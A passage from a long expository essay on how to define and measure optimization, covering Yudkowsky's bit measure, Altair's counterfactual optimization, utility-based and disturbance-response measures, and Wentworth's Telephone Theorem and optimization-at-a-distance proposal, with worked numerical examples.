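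Under a stricter version of the test, a region would pass only if altering it could redirect the optimization instead of merely stopping it. Damage to the liver can leave a person too ill to earn, but it is hard to think of a change to the liver that would make the same person pursue another goal with equal skill, as a change to the brain could. The stricter test therefore rules out the liver, the heart and the air. But it tends to pick out wherever a system stores its goal. In the square-root program, for example, the region that passes most easily is the one that holds the number 2. Flint warns against treating a robot's memory registers as the true engine, apart from the machinery that puts their contents into effect.

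## Measuring how much optimization has occurred

A robot that places a vase within a centimeter of its mark and one that only gets it within a meter can both belong to optimizing systems under Flint's definition. The more accurate robot seems to do more optimizing, but Flint counts the vase only as inside or outside the target set. Several researchers have tried to quantify the difference, and the best-known attempt came twelve years before Flint's essay.

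### Yudkowsky's bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a preference ordering, which ranks all possible outcomes, and a reference distribution $p$, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. To score an outcome $x$, one adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high and takes the negative logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

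Each additional bit means the probability of doing at least as well by chance is half as large. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these probabilities quickly become tiny. It would take far more than a trillion random rearrangements of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible.

| Heads | Sequences with exactly this many | Probability of at least this many | Bits |
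|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 0 |

Someone who turns all three coins heads up by hand scores 3 bits. But fair tosses score 0.82 bits on average, so a positive score doesn't show that anything was optimizing.

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimizer. One of his readers objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The score measures only how unlikely the result is without an optimizer, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the result is with one.

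The measure avoids the conflict between convergence and Liouville's theorem by counting only what the ordering ranks. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch and adds at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The score still goes up because nobody cares about the photon. Yudkowsky notes that the second law would make optimization impossible if people cared equally about every variable.

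Wentworth's algebraic solver, which Flint's definition excludes, also gets a score. If the answer can be any whole number from −500 to 500, all equally likely, then finding the minimum of $x^2 - 6x$ scores $\log_2 1001$, or about 10 bits. A program that always writes 3 gets the same score on this function. But over many functions, with the minimum equally likely to be at any of the 1,001 numbers, the solver scores about 10 bits every time and the other program averages fewer than 2.

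The score does not depend on how the system reached the outcome. Another reader compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks, and thought the second task took more optimization power even if both results were equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which he wanted to keep separate. Effort depends on the method of search, and the same problem may be much harder for one mind than for another.

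### Target sets and orderings

A target set is an ordering with only two ranks, so Yudkowsky's measure can be applied to Flint's systems. A ball whose position narrows by 13 bits as it settles in a valley, for example, scores 13 bits. An ordering with more ranks allows finer distinctions. One of Flint's readers imagined an AI that makes as many dogs as possible, and thought it should still count as optimizing if it ended up one dog short.

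Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who raised the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, suggested that Flint replace target sets with utility functions, which assign a number to each state. Flint's definition requires a system to "evolve towards" its target. Ngo argued that this means either that the system reaches the target or that one can tell when it is getting closer. Telling when it is getting closer requires ranking the states along the way, and once the states are ranked, a sharp boundary around the target set adds little.

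Ngo was unsure about Flint's objection that every system would fit some ordering, and gave the example of a universe containing only a box with a rock in it. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the system doesn't seem to climb any ordering except the trivial one that ranks all states equally. Flint agreed that the trivial ordering shouldn't count and became more open to using orderings, provided one could measure how tightly they constrain a system. He wanted this measure to be zero for the trivial ordering, and he wanted a way to handle an ordering by entropy, which almost every isolated system would climb.

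Yudkowsky's measure meets both requests. If all states rank equally, every outcome scores 0 bits. If higher-entropy states rank higher and all microscopic configurations are equally likely, nearly all configurations rank near the top, so reaching one of them scores almost 0 bits.

Flint's objection still applies to any system that never returns to an earlier state, because one can rank the states in the order the system visits them. The objection doesn't apply to a system that cycles, because a ranking that rose at every step would place each state above itself. But many physical systems don't repeat exactly, so rankings invented afterwards remain a problem for any measure of this kind.

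### Orderings that nobody holds

For Yudkowsky, the ordering represents an agent's preferences. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, removes the agent in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). In one of his examples, probes land on a planet and roll to the bottom of its craters. The ordering ranks lower positions above higher ones, although nothing in the crater prefers them. It can compare any two states and allows ties, but it doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. Dovetail takes the same approach in *Order-theoretic optimization* and points out that an ordering alone can show whether a trajectory is moving up the ordering. Comparing the strength of two trajectories requires something more, such as a probability distribution.

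Altair calls Yudkowsky's score the "absolute optimization" of a state. The "relative optimization" between two states is the difference between their scores. Going from one head to three is 3 − 0.19 = 2.81 bits of relative optimization, and going back is −2.81. These differences add up along a trajectory.

But a system may climb an ordering by default. To allow for this, Altair proposes "counterfactual optimization" in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023). If $\Delta(x)$ is the relative optimization over $t$ steps from the starting state $x$, one subtracts the average of $\Delta$ over some set $S$ of starting states:

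$$\Delta(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \Delta(y)$$

The average includes every trajectory from $S$, so computing it doesn't require separating an agent from its environment. The obvious alternative, removing the optimizer and seeing what happens without it, requires identifying the optimizer first. Altair credits Flint's focus on the whole system with suggesting a way to avoid that step.

The spring-loaded door can illustrate all three quantities. Suppose that the four states are equally likely, that $S$ contains all of them, and that shut ranks above half open, which ranks above wide open.

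| Starting state | Bits at the start | Bits after two steps | Relative optimization | Counterfactual optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wide open, spring whole) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B (half open, spring whole) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C (shut, spring whole) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.75 |
| D (wide open, spring broken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |

The shut door and the broken door get the same negative score, because neither improves but the average door does. The shut door has no room to improve, so counterfactual optimization shouldn't be read as a measure of how well a system works.

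The result also depends on $S$. Water that stays in a capped bottle has a relative optimization of zero, which agrees with Flint's conclusion about the bottle cap. But suppose $S$ contains equal numbers of capped and open bottles, with one water molecule considered in each. A molecule that drifts out of a one-liter bottle into a 30-cubic-meter room loses about 15 bits, so the average is about −7.5 and the molecule in the capped bottle has a relative optimization of about +7.5. A reader of Altair's draft suggested that the cap doesn't count as an optimizer for another reason, because it wouldn't keep the water in if its surroundings changed. Altair doubts that any single number can capture this kind of robustness.

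Altair also suggests reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time and looking at how it changes along a trajectory. A score that falls for a while and then rises steeply could indicate an agent that accepts worse states now to reach better ones later.

### When the size of an improvement matters

An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses utilities. One difficulty is that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization.

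One argument for including utilities in a measure of optimization uses three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome worth 3 scores 0.58 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. An action that leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability scores higher, at 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

One candidate measure weights the probability of each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. This makes the score depend on outcomes that cannot happen. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who proposed the measure, mistakenly say that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but it raises the score towards Yudkowsky's figure, which is $\log_2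 3$ here. Their objection to the measure still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score in either direction.

Another method, from Wentworth, turns utilities into probabilities, but its bits are just units of expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits.

They then listed what a good measure should do. Let $p$ be the default distribution over outcomes, $p_a$ the distribution after action $a$, and $u$ the utility function.

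1. Small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ make only small changes in the measure.
2. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to $u$ changes nothing.
4. The measure is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
5. Higher expected utility gives a higher measure.
6. For a random choice between two actions, the measure is the weighted average of their separate measures.
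7. The measure is "interesting and not weird".

Their main result is that conditions 1 to 6 leave only measures of the form

$$\mathrm{OP} = c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]\big)$$

where the positive factor $c$ may depend on $p$ and $u$ but not on the action.

The proof depends mainly on condition 6, which implies that the measure is an average of separate scores $v(x)$ for the outcomes. Condition 5 implies that averaging $v$ ranks all distributions in the same order as averaging $u$. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that $v = cu + d$ for some constants $c > 0$ and $d$. Condition 4 requires the average of $v$ under the default distribution $p$ to be zero, so $d = -c\,\mathbb{E}_p[u]$.

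MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't find such a measure interesting, because it is just the gain in expected utility in different units. They call the result only moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven conditions, because a clever choice of $c$ might still be interesting.

The conflict is sharper if $u$ can give every outcome the same value. If we divide $u$ by 10, then by 100, and so on, the measure never changes, by condition 2, but the utilities all approach zero. Condition 4 makes the measure zero when all utilities are zero, so by condition 1 it must have been zero all along, which contradicts condition 5. The result therefore needs to exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value.

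With that exclusion, $c$ could be 1 divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. This meets the first six conditions but lets impossible outcomes affect the measure again. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default avoids that, but is undefined when the default leaves no uncertainty about utility.

The alternative is to drop a condition. Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping condition 6 and measuring optimization as the smallest change to the default, in relative entropy, that would do at least as well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later developed a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It applies to causal models and decision processes, and can use either a known utility function or a class of candidate utility functions.

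### Measuring the response to a disturbance

J Bostock's measure, from 2022, doesn't start with an ordering or utilities. It compares how far a disturbance spreads with and without a response from the suspected optimizer. Let $w_p$ be the variable that someone disturbs, $w_f$ a later variable, and $A$ the part that may be optimizing. One changes $w_p$ slightly and records the change in $w_f$, first with $A$ free to respond and then with $A$ fixed to the values it would have had without the disturbance. In bits, the measure is

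$$\mathrm{Op} = -\log_2 \left| \frac{(\partial w_f / \partial w_p)_{A\ \text{free}}}{(\partial w_f / \partial w_p)_{A\ \text{fixed}}} \right|$$

If $A$'s response halves the effect of the disturbance, the score is 1 bit. If $A$ doesn't depend on $w_p$, the two derivatives are equal and the score is zero. Bostock concludes that the ability to optimize is related to the ability to gather information.

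A simple thermostat removes a fraction $k$ of the gap between the room's temperature and 25 °C at each step. If its output is fixed, warming the room by one degree leaves it one degree warmer. If it can respond, the extra warmth shrinks to $(1-k)^t$ degrees after $t$ steps. After 100 steps, this gives 1.45 bits for $k = 0.01$ and 2.91 bits for $k = 0.02$. The result of Bostock's thermostat simulation also doubled when $k$ was raised to 0.02. Adding a large, regular swing in temperature made no difference, because the swing affects the disturbed and undisturbed rooms equally.

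Bostock also simulated a thermostat with limited power, like a real heater. It can change the temperature by at most a fixed amount per step, and the room starts between 5 °C and 45 °C. Bostock subtracted the ratio of the two derivatives from 1 and integrated the result over these starting temperatures. The total was 19.961 with a limit of one degree per step and 9.980 with a limit of half a degree.

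Each total is the number of degrees by which the range of temperatures narrows. In ten steps of at most one degree, a room at 5 °C warms to 15 °C and a room at 45 °C cools to 35 °C, so the range shrinks from 40 degrees to 20 and the integral is 20. With half the power, the range shrinks by 10 degrees. Bostock's total is therefore close to Flint's idea of a broad set leading to a smaller one, with the narrowing measured in degrees.

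Bostock also applied the measure to the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection that is chaotic for some settings and settles down for others. Even around a stable equilibrium, the measure can be negative. To see how, take the settings

$$\dot x = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot y = x(20 - z) - y, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The system has a stable equilibrium at $z = 19$, with $x$ and $y$ both about 7.12. Near it, small disturbances die out slowly, halving about every 4.5 units of time. If $x$ is fixed at its equilibrium value, a disturbance to $y$ halves about every 0.4 units. The disturbance lasts longer when $x$ can respond, so $x$ eventually gets a negative score. But $z$ gets a positive score for correcting disturbances to $x$, since a push to $x$ would never fully disappear if $z$ were fixed.

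Near this equilibrium the system meets Flint's definition, although one part's response slows the convergence. Bostock's measure can show this slowing only because someone has already chosen which variable to treat as $A$, so it requires dividing the system, as Krakovna and Kumar's masks do.

### What counts as chance

Yudkowsky's and Altair's measures need a reference distribution instead. *How to measure optimisation power* objected early on that it isn't clear what "a million random tries" means. Altair considers a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from another planet. The reference distribution could be uniform over all the space containing both planets, over every outcome that releases the same amount of energy, or over every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. He notes that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising the outcome becomes.

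If someone knows the exact starting state and the rule $F$, the outcome has probability 1 and scores 0 bits. For a deterministic system, the score is positive only if the reference distribution leaves out some of this information. One reader in a discussion of these measures found this unsatisfying and compared it to saying that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them.

The choice of variables causes a related problem. One of Flint's readers raised it using dummy variables that always reset to zero. Suppose the description of the door includes 100 switches that always turn themselves off. The system now has $4 \times 2^{100}$ states. The basin contains $3 \times 2^{100}$ of these, and the target set contains only one, the shut door with every switch off. The ratio of basin to target is $2^{100}$ times what it was, although the door works no better. If all the states are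 equally likely, reaching the target scores 102 bits instead of 2.

Ranking states only by the door's position solves this problem. The door is shut in a quarter of the states, however the switches are set, so the score stays at 2 bits. But this works only if someone has already decided that the switches don't matter. The same reader gave a more realistic example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If all values are equally likely, the program scores 8 bits for an 8-bit variable and 64 bits for a 64-bit one, though the task is no harder with 64.

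### Preferring simple descriptions

A natural fix is to prefer simple orderings and simple descriptions of the system. Altair supports this with the example of a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. A fair coin is just as unlikely to produce any other sequence of 20 tosses, yet only some sequences make people suspect a trick. Suppose the prior probability of a fair coin is 0.999 and that of a coin that always lands heads is 0.0001. After 20 heads, the trick coin is about 100 times as likely as the fair one. For a random-looking sequence, one could propose a coin rigged to produce exactly that sequence, but there are about a million such hypotheses, and the prior probability has to be divided among them.

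The same reasoning counts against orderings invented after the fact. If a system has $N$ equally likely states, ranking its final state above all the others gives a score of $\log_2 N$ bits, but specifying that state generally takes about $\log_2 N$ bits too. In a similar test from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a message that describes what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of later events by more than the message's own length. One exact arrangement of billiard balls fails this test as a target because describing it takes about as many bits as it saves.

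Simplicity is less effective against the dummy variables. The reader who raised them suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, which would remove invented switches, since they don't help to predict anything else, but not real ones. A machine that clears a million memory cells scores a million bits if every pattern is equally likely, but its target, "all zeros", has one of the shortest possible descriptions, and specifying the number of cells adds only about 20 bits.

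This machine would fail another of Yudkowsky's conditions, that no better description leaves out optimization. It is enough to say that the machine clears its memory, just as it is enough to say that a trick coin always lands heads. He thinks talk of optimization is worthwhile when someone can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps leading to it. He accepts that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's brain as one predicts a machine, without needing to mention the person's goals.

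Altair hopes to make the judgment more objective with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. No general procedure can calculate this length. The length also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that doesn't grow with the description. The constant hardly matters for a very long description, but it could easily exceed the 20 bits in a sequence of 20 coin tosses.

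Looking for simple end states has some theoretical support. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that the best and worst solutions to a problem are, under certain circumstances, more likely to have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that coincidences among such solutions are more likely than under a purely random model. If so, a simple end state may rank highest under several simple orderings at once, and neither its score nor its simplicity would show which ordering the system was climbing. To find out, an observer would have to disturb the system in a way that separates the orderings, as Wright proposed to do by shining artificial light on plankton.

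## Optimization at a distance

Wentworth's May 2022 proposal, like Krakovna and Kumar's masks and Bostock's measure, starts with a boundary around the suspected optimizer, but it leaves out most of what crosses that boundary.

### Three problems with a cut through the world

*Optimization at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2022) represents an agent and its surroundings as a causal graph. Each node is a variable, such as the position of a switch, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. A cut through the graph serves as the Cartesian boundary, so the arrows that cross it are the agent's observations and actions. The agent's actions should steer some nodes towards particular values.

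This picture counts too many things as actions. A person's hair constantly bumps into air molecules, and each bump is an arrow across the cut, though nobody would call it an action. It is also unclear where to draw the cut. Wentworth often identifies with the car rather than his body when he drives, and he notes that people who lose a limb stop identifying with it. Finally, someone could draw a cut around a rock, call all its effects on its surroundings actions, and claim that the rock "wants" to do exactly what it does.

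Wentworth deals with the rock by counting only the steering of variables that are far from the agent. Two parts of the graph are far apart if many layers of other variables lie between them. Someone planning a party acts today to affect an evening next week, and the layers could be snapshots of the world at each moment in between. A reinforcement learner is usually far from its reward, because its actions affect the reward through a long chain of causes in the environment.

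### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth deals with the hair and the car using a result he had published in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next.

Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the layers it passes through. Each layer must screen off the ones before it, which means that once someone knows $M_n$, the earlier layers reveal nothing more about the later ones. In a causal graph, this holds if all influence from earlier layers has to pass through $M_n$. The mutual information $I(M_0; M_n)$ is the number of bits that layer $n$ reveals about the original, and it must be finite at the start. No processing can add information about the original, so

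$$I(M_0; M_1) \ge I(M_0; M_2) \ge I(M_0; M_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

A sequence that never rises and never goes below zero approaches a limit. Close to that limit, each layer must pass on almost all the information it still has about $M_0$.

The theorem also describes how information can pass from $M_n$ to $M_{n+1}$ without any loss. There must be functions $f$ and $g$ such that

$$f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1})$$

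with probability 1, and these values must carry everything that either layer reveals about $M_0$. Wentworth calls the equation a deterministic constraint. In the game, the length of the message could survive indefinitely if every whispered message were exactly as long as the one before.

Suppose each message names a color, red or blue, and a shape, round or square, and all four combinations are equally likely. The players always repeat the color correctly but get the shape wrong 10% of the time. After $n$ repetitions, the shape matches the original with probability $(1 + 0.8^n)/2$.

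| Repetitions | Chance that the shape is right | Bits about the color | Bits about the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 1 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 55% | 1 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 1 | 0.0001 |

A line of 20 players who are each right 90% of the time passes on practically nothing about the shape. Only the color survives a long line, so it is the abstract summary of the original message.

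The screening-off condition doesn't hold for single words of a text, because something mentioned pages earlier can affect what comes next. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) uses the decay of mutual information to argue that Markov models, in which this kind of screening off does hold, would approximate natural languages poorly.

Wentworth applies the theorem to a box of gas, with snapshots of all the molecules as the layers. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay constant, so they can carry information over long periods, and he expects all other information about the molecules to be lost. Chaos alone would not cause this loss, because in classical mechanics the exact state of an isolated gas at one moment determines its exact state at every other. A complete snapshot taken a year later would therefore still contain all the information in the first.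 Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies. One could instead leave details out of the snapshots, but then each snapshot might no longer screen off the earlier ones. The result depends on what the description includes, as Flint's convergence does.

### Information that survives without exact copying

The constraints don't have to be exact at every layer if they become more exact along the way. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, throws the original away, and then does the same with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $2^k$ pieces at layer $k$, so their new errors add only $\sigma^2/2^k$ to the variance of the average length. After $n$ layers, the total variance is

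$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{2^n}\right) = \sigma^2\left(1 - \tfrac1{2^n}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 millimeter, the average length at a very distant layer is still only about 1 millimeter off. With one copy per layer, the variance would be $n\sigma^2$, which grows without limit. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023) likewise warns against assuming that only exact constraints can carry information over infinite distances.

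Other researchers have questioned how much the theorem shows. One reader of Wentworth's post found the mathematics nearly tautological and noted that the proof assumed the information stops decreasing at some layer, although it could keep decreasing ever more slowly. Lawrence Chan later proved the theorem formally for *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review he wrote with Leon Lang and Erik Jenner. Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, objected that the theorem applies only to infinitely many layers and that its conclusion isn't the limit of any sensible result about finitely many layers.

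Part of the argument applies to finite chains. If a message starts with 10 bits and passes through 1,000 layers, at most 100 of those layers can each remove 0.1 bits or more. But this doesn't show that a layer that loses little information nearly satisfies an exact constraint. Wentworth needs a result like that for the party, which is only finitely many layers away.

### Actions as summaries

Wentworth uses the theorem to redefine actions and observations. An agent's actions are the part of its influence that reaches distant layers, and its observations are the part of the distant world's influence that reaches it. Bumps between hair and air molecules no longer count, because they affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure.

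One reader objected that viruses are small but can have large consequences. Wentworth agreed that the physical size of an interaction is an imperfect guide to its importance. The new definition can handle this case because a virus copies itself, and its copies can carry its influence much as the growing number of strings carries the original length.

The boundary between agent and environment can now be moved. In the game of Telephone, the agent could be the first player alone or the first five players together. In both cases, the color is the information that reaches the end of the line. Similarly, the boundary around a driver could be drawn at the skin, where the outputs are movements of hands and feet, or at the car's tires, where the outputs are forces on the road. Either way, a friend waiting in another town learns only the car's arrival time. Wentworth adds that one could stop thinking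 of the boundary as a particular cut at all.

This loosens the Cartesian boundary but doesn't remove it. Flint can call a chamber with a building crew an optimizing system without saying where the crew ends, but Wentworth still needs an agent at one end, a target at the other, and enough layers between them for the cut to move. The theorem also doesn't determine how far the cut can move. If the agent includes the first thousand players, the summary is still the color, although few people would consider those players one agent.

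The new definitions also need more than the theorem provides. The theorem fixes the original message and follows what later layers reveal about it. Defining actions requires a summary at the agent's end that is enough to predict the agent's effects on everything far away. The reader who found the mathematics close to a tautology doubted that the theorem shows when one can discard the other information about nearby things.

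Wentworth pictures an agent as a phased array, a set of small antennas timed so that their waves add up. If 100 equal antennas are in phase in some direction, the wave there is 100 times as high as one antenna's and carries 10,000 times the power. With random timing, it carries only 100 times the power on average. By analogy, many small actions can have a strong distant effect if something coordinates them. *Distributed Decisions* (2022) extends the idea to actions that are far from each other. A company's cashier and its factory workers make decisions based mostly on local information, but if an item costs 10 cents more to make, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more.

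In the discussion of that post, Wentworth agreed that a conserved summary probably has to meet further conditions to count as an action. His posts had not established a causal direction that would distinguish actions from observations. He also had no precise answer to how far, or over what kind of distance, the information must survive. This affects ordinary cases. As a reader pointed out, people in the distant future may see a house but not the actions that built it, and eventually the house will be gone too.

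### The dynamic programming objection

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, had suggested a couple of years earlier that optimization far away might be important. Wentworth's response at the time was based on dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from a final outcome to the value of each earlier step. If an agent wants a distant variable $X$ to have a high utility $u(X)$, one can define a utility for its action $A$:

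$$u'(A) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A)]$$

Here $do(A)$ means that the agent sets $A$, rather than someone observing its value. An agent that maximizes the expected value of $u(X)$ also maximizes $u'(A)$. Suppose a party is worth 10, and sending invitations raises its probability from 10% to 90%. Sending them is worth 9 and not sending them is worth 1, so one could say that the planner likes to send invitations, and the distance to the party seems to make no difference.

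By 2022, Wentworth no longer considered this a problem. Every goal about distant things has an equivalent goal about actions, but he pointed out that the converse doesn't always hold. In an endless game of Telephone, the first player might say "red" because of a preference about what players far down the line hear. Such a preference couldn't explain saying "round", because the shape doesn't affect what those players hear.

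This reply is weaker, however, when the line is finite. After 20 repetitions, saying "round" instead of "square" still raises the chance that the last player hears "round" from 49.4% to 50.6%. Someone who values saying "round" at 1 therefore makes the same choice as someone who values the last player hearing it at 87. The noise makes the influence very weak, but the distant goal can still be attributed. Attribution would be impossible only if a layer erased the difference completely, such as a player who said "round" whatever they heard. So a finite version of Wentworth's account also needs to measure how much influence arrives, which his next post on the subject begins to do.

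### Does the requirement exclude anything?

Wentworth acknowledged that he hadn't shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't. He planned to show this in a later post. Two results from 2024 cover part of the claim.

Wentworth's *Coherence of caches and agents* (2024) considers someone who chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. If these choices reflect strict preferences about final outcomes, they are inconsistent, because a cookie would have to be worth more than itself. But if each choice can earn its own reward, some set of rewards will fit these choices or any others. Wentworth concludes that short-term goals are compatible with any behavior, even a rock's, and that only long-term goals restrict behavior.

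*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), which he wrote with David Lorell, makes this more general. In its setting, the present state and action determine the next state, the agent sees the whole state, and only the state at the final time $T$ has value. The best value achievable from state $s$ at time $t$ is then

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s'} V(s', t+1)$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one step. The theorem says that some policies aren't optimal for any set of final values except one that makes all final states equally good. These are the policies whose inconsistent choices, linked together, connect every final state to every other.

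For example, suppose an agent can always move between two rooms but stays in whichever one it is in. The left room must be worth at least as much as the right, since the agent stays there when it could leave, and the same reasoning applies to the right room. The rooms must therefore be equally good, so the agent isn't pursuing any particular outcome.

This proves that the requirement is nontrivial in a simple case, but the result depends on which options we attribute to the system. A rock also stays wherever someone puts it. If we suppose that the rock could have moved, the theorem excludes it, like the agent with two rooms. But if we suppose, more realistically, that the rock had no alternative, it never makes an inconsistent choice and its behavior is optimal for every goal. We have to separate the policy from its options before applying the theorem, and Wentworth had hoped to make it matter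 less where we separate them.

The proof also doesn't require the distance to span many layers. The two-room example still works if the agent makes only one move before time $T$, because the goal concerns the final state and ignores the move itself. Wentworth and Lorell expect the conclusion to hold more generally, but say that the proof fails completely when there is uncertainty about the current state.

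### Bacteria, rocks and nearby goals

A reader of *Optimization at a Distance* doubted that agents always optimize distant things, because bacteria follow gradients of chemicals that are right next to them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far in time from its current decision. He had studied this behavior and describes it in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. An *E. coli* bacterium uses molecules on its surface to track whether the sugar around it is increasing. It keeps swimming if the sugar is increasing, but if the sugar is decreasing, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Although each choice is local, bacteria in a tray converge on a sugar cube fairly quickly.

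The reply lets rocks count as optimizers as well as bacteria. A rock's future state is as far away in time as a bacterium's, and the rock's present state strongly influences it. Another reader suggested on these grounds that a rock optimizes for continuing to be a rock. Wentworth granted that one can arguably interpret a rock as optimizing itself, but he didn't find this interesting, since putting a rock in a room leaves the rest of the room basically unchanged.

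The reader who brought up bacteria also imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock. The rock's state then affects distant things, but it seems odd to call the rock the optimizer, or the rock and the person together. Wentworth said that his post gave only some necessary conditions and wasn't meant to settle which boundaries are natural. It left out at least one other condition, that the optimization must be robust to changes in the environment. He thought this condition is why a rock doesn't look like an optimizer.

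This is a substantial concession, because Flint's definition starts from robustness. With this condition, Wentworth could distinguish the bacterium from the rock. If someone moves the sugar cube, the bacterium ends up somewhere else with plenty of sugar, whereas the rock doesn't respond to changes around it. But he would also have to specify which changes count, as Krakovna and Kumar do with their set of contexts.

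Martín Soto, another reader, asked about an agent that cares only about things close to itself. He suggested that it would usually have to influence distant things too, to keep the nearby ones as it wants them. Wentworth answered that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as a means, he probably doesn't care about the agent, because it will stay in its corner of the universe and mostly be irrelevant to him. That is a good reason to study other agents first, but such an agent could still be optimizing.

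### Feedback and failure

The phased array sends influence outwards and receives nothing back. One reader thought this left out one of the harder parts of agency, the long sequences in which an agent and its environment take turns affecting each other. Wentworth agreed that an agency model should have influence going both ways and said the analogy could easily be changed to a combined transmitter and receiver. *Distributed Decisions* also allows the optimizer and its target to affect each other.

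However, the picture is easier to change than the layers. If someone planning a party keeps calling the guests, the planner is part of every snapshot of the world between today and the party. The layers no longer separate the agent from its target, and the most durable trace of today's plan may be in the planner's calendar. Wentworth's argument about moving the cut doesn't directly apply here.

Shimi objected that Wentworth had assumed away a harder problem. It is easy to tell a rock from a human, but an incompetent agent may look as if it has no goal unless one already knows how it works inside. For Shimi, the problem is more like distinguishing a poorly understood thing that acts like a chimp from an agent that is trying to destroy you. Wentworth didn't reply to this point.

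Looking farther from the agent could make Shimi's problem worse. If a planner puts the wrong date on every invitation, no party takes place, and an observer who looks only at the planned evening finds the same empty room as if nobody had planned anything. The invitations would have been better evidence of the goal, and they are close to the agent.

### A text sent into empty space

Lang asked about a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space and may never hit anything. The text survives as the light travels, so the beam contains a rich abstract summary at a great distance. Lang thought the beam should probably count as optimization because it propagates its own content into its future state, but he wasn't sure. Wentworth didn't answer him.

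The amount of information about a source that survives at a distance does not measure how much the source steered the outcome. Suppose the laser's text is a million bits long. If the laser sends a random text, with every text equally likely, a distant receiver gets a million bits of information about the source, but on Yudkowsky's measure the laser scores practically zero on average for producing any text specified beforehand. If the laser always sends the same text, a receiver who knows this learns nothing about the source from the light, but the laser scores a million bits for producing that text if the reference distribution makes every text equally likely.

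The laser with the fixed text gives distant light particular values, so it seems to meet Wentworth's description of steering, but it fails the test of robustness that he left out of his post. If a dust cloud absorbs the light, the laser keeps shining in the same direction and the text goes no farther. An operator who wanted someone to read the text could notice that no reply had come and aim the laser around the cloud.

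## How much influence survives over a distance

Wentworth measures how much influence reaches a distant place by comparing two probability distributions over the same variables, one with the optimizer acting and one without it. The comparison comes from information theory, which relates the probability of a message to the length of the best code for it. He had used the same relation a year earlier to restate utility maximization.

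### Utility as the length of a description

Efficient codes use short strings for common messages and long ones for rare messages. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for E and four symbols for Q. If a model gives an outcome $x$ the probability $Q(x)$, the best code for that model spends $\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(x)}$ bits on $x$, so an outcome with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. (The lengths don't have to be whole numbers, because one can encode many outcomes together.)

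In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth turns a utility function $u$ into a model of this kind. For a finite set of outcomes and any positive number $\alpha$, let

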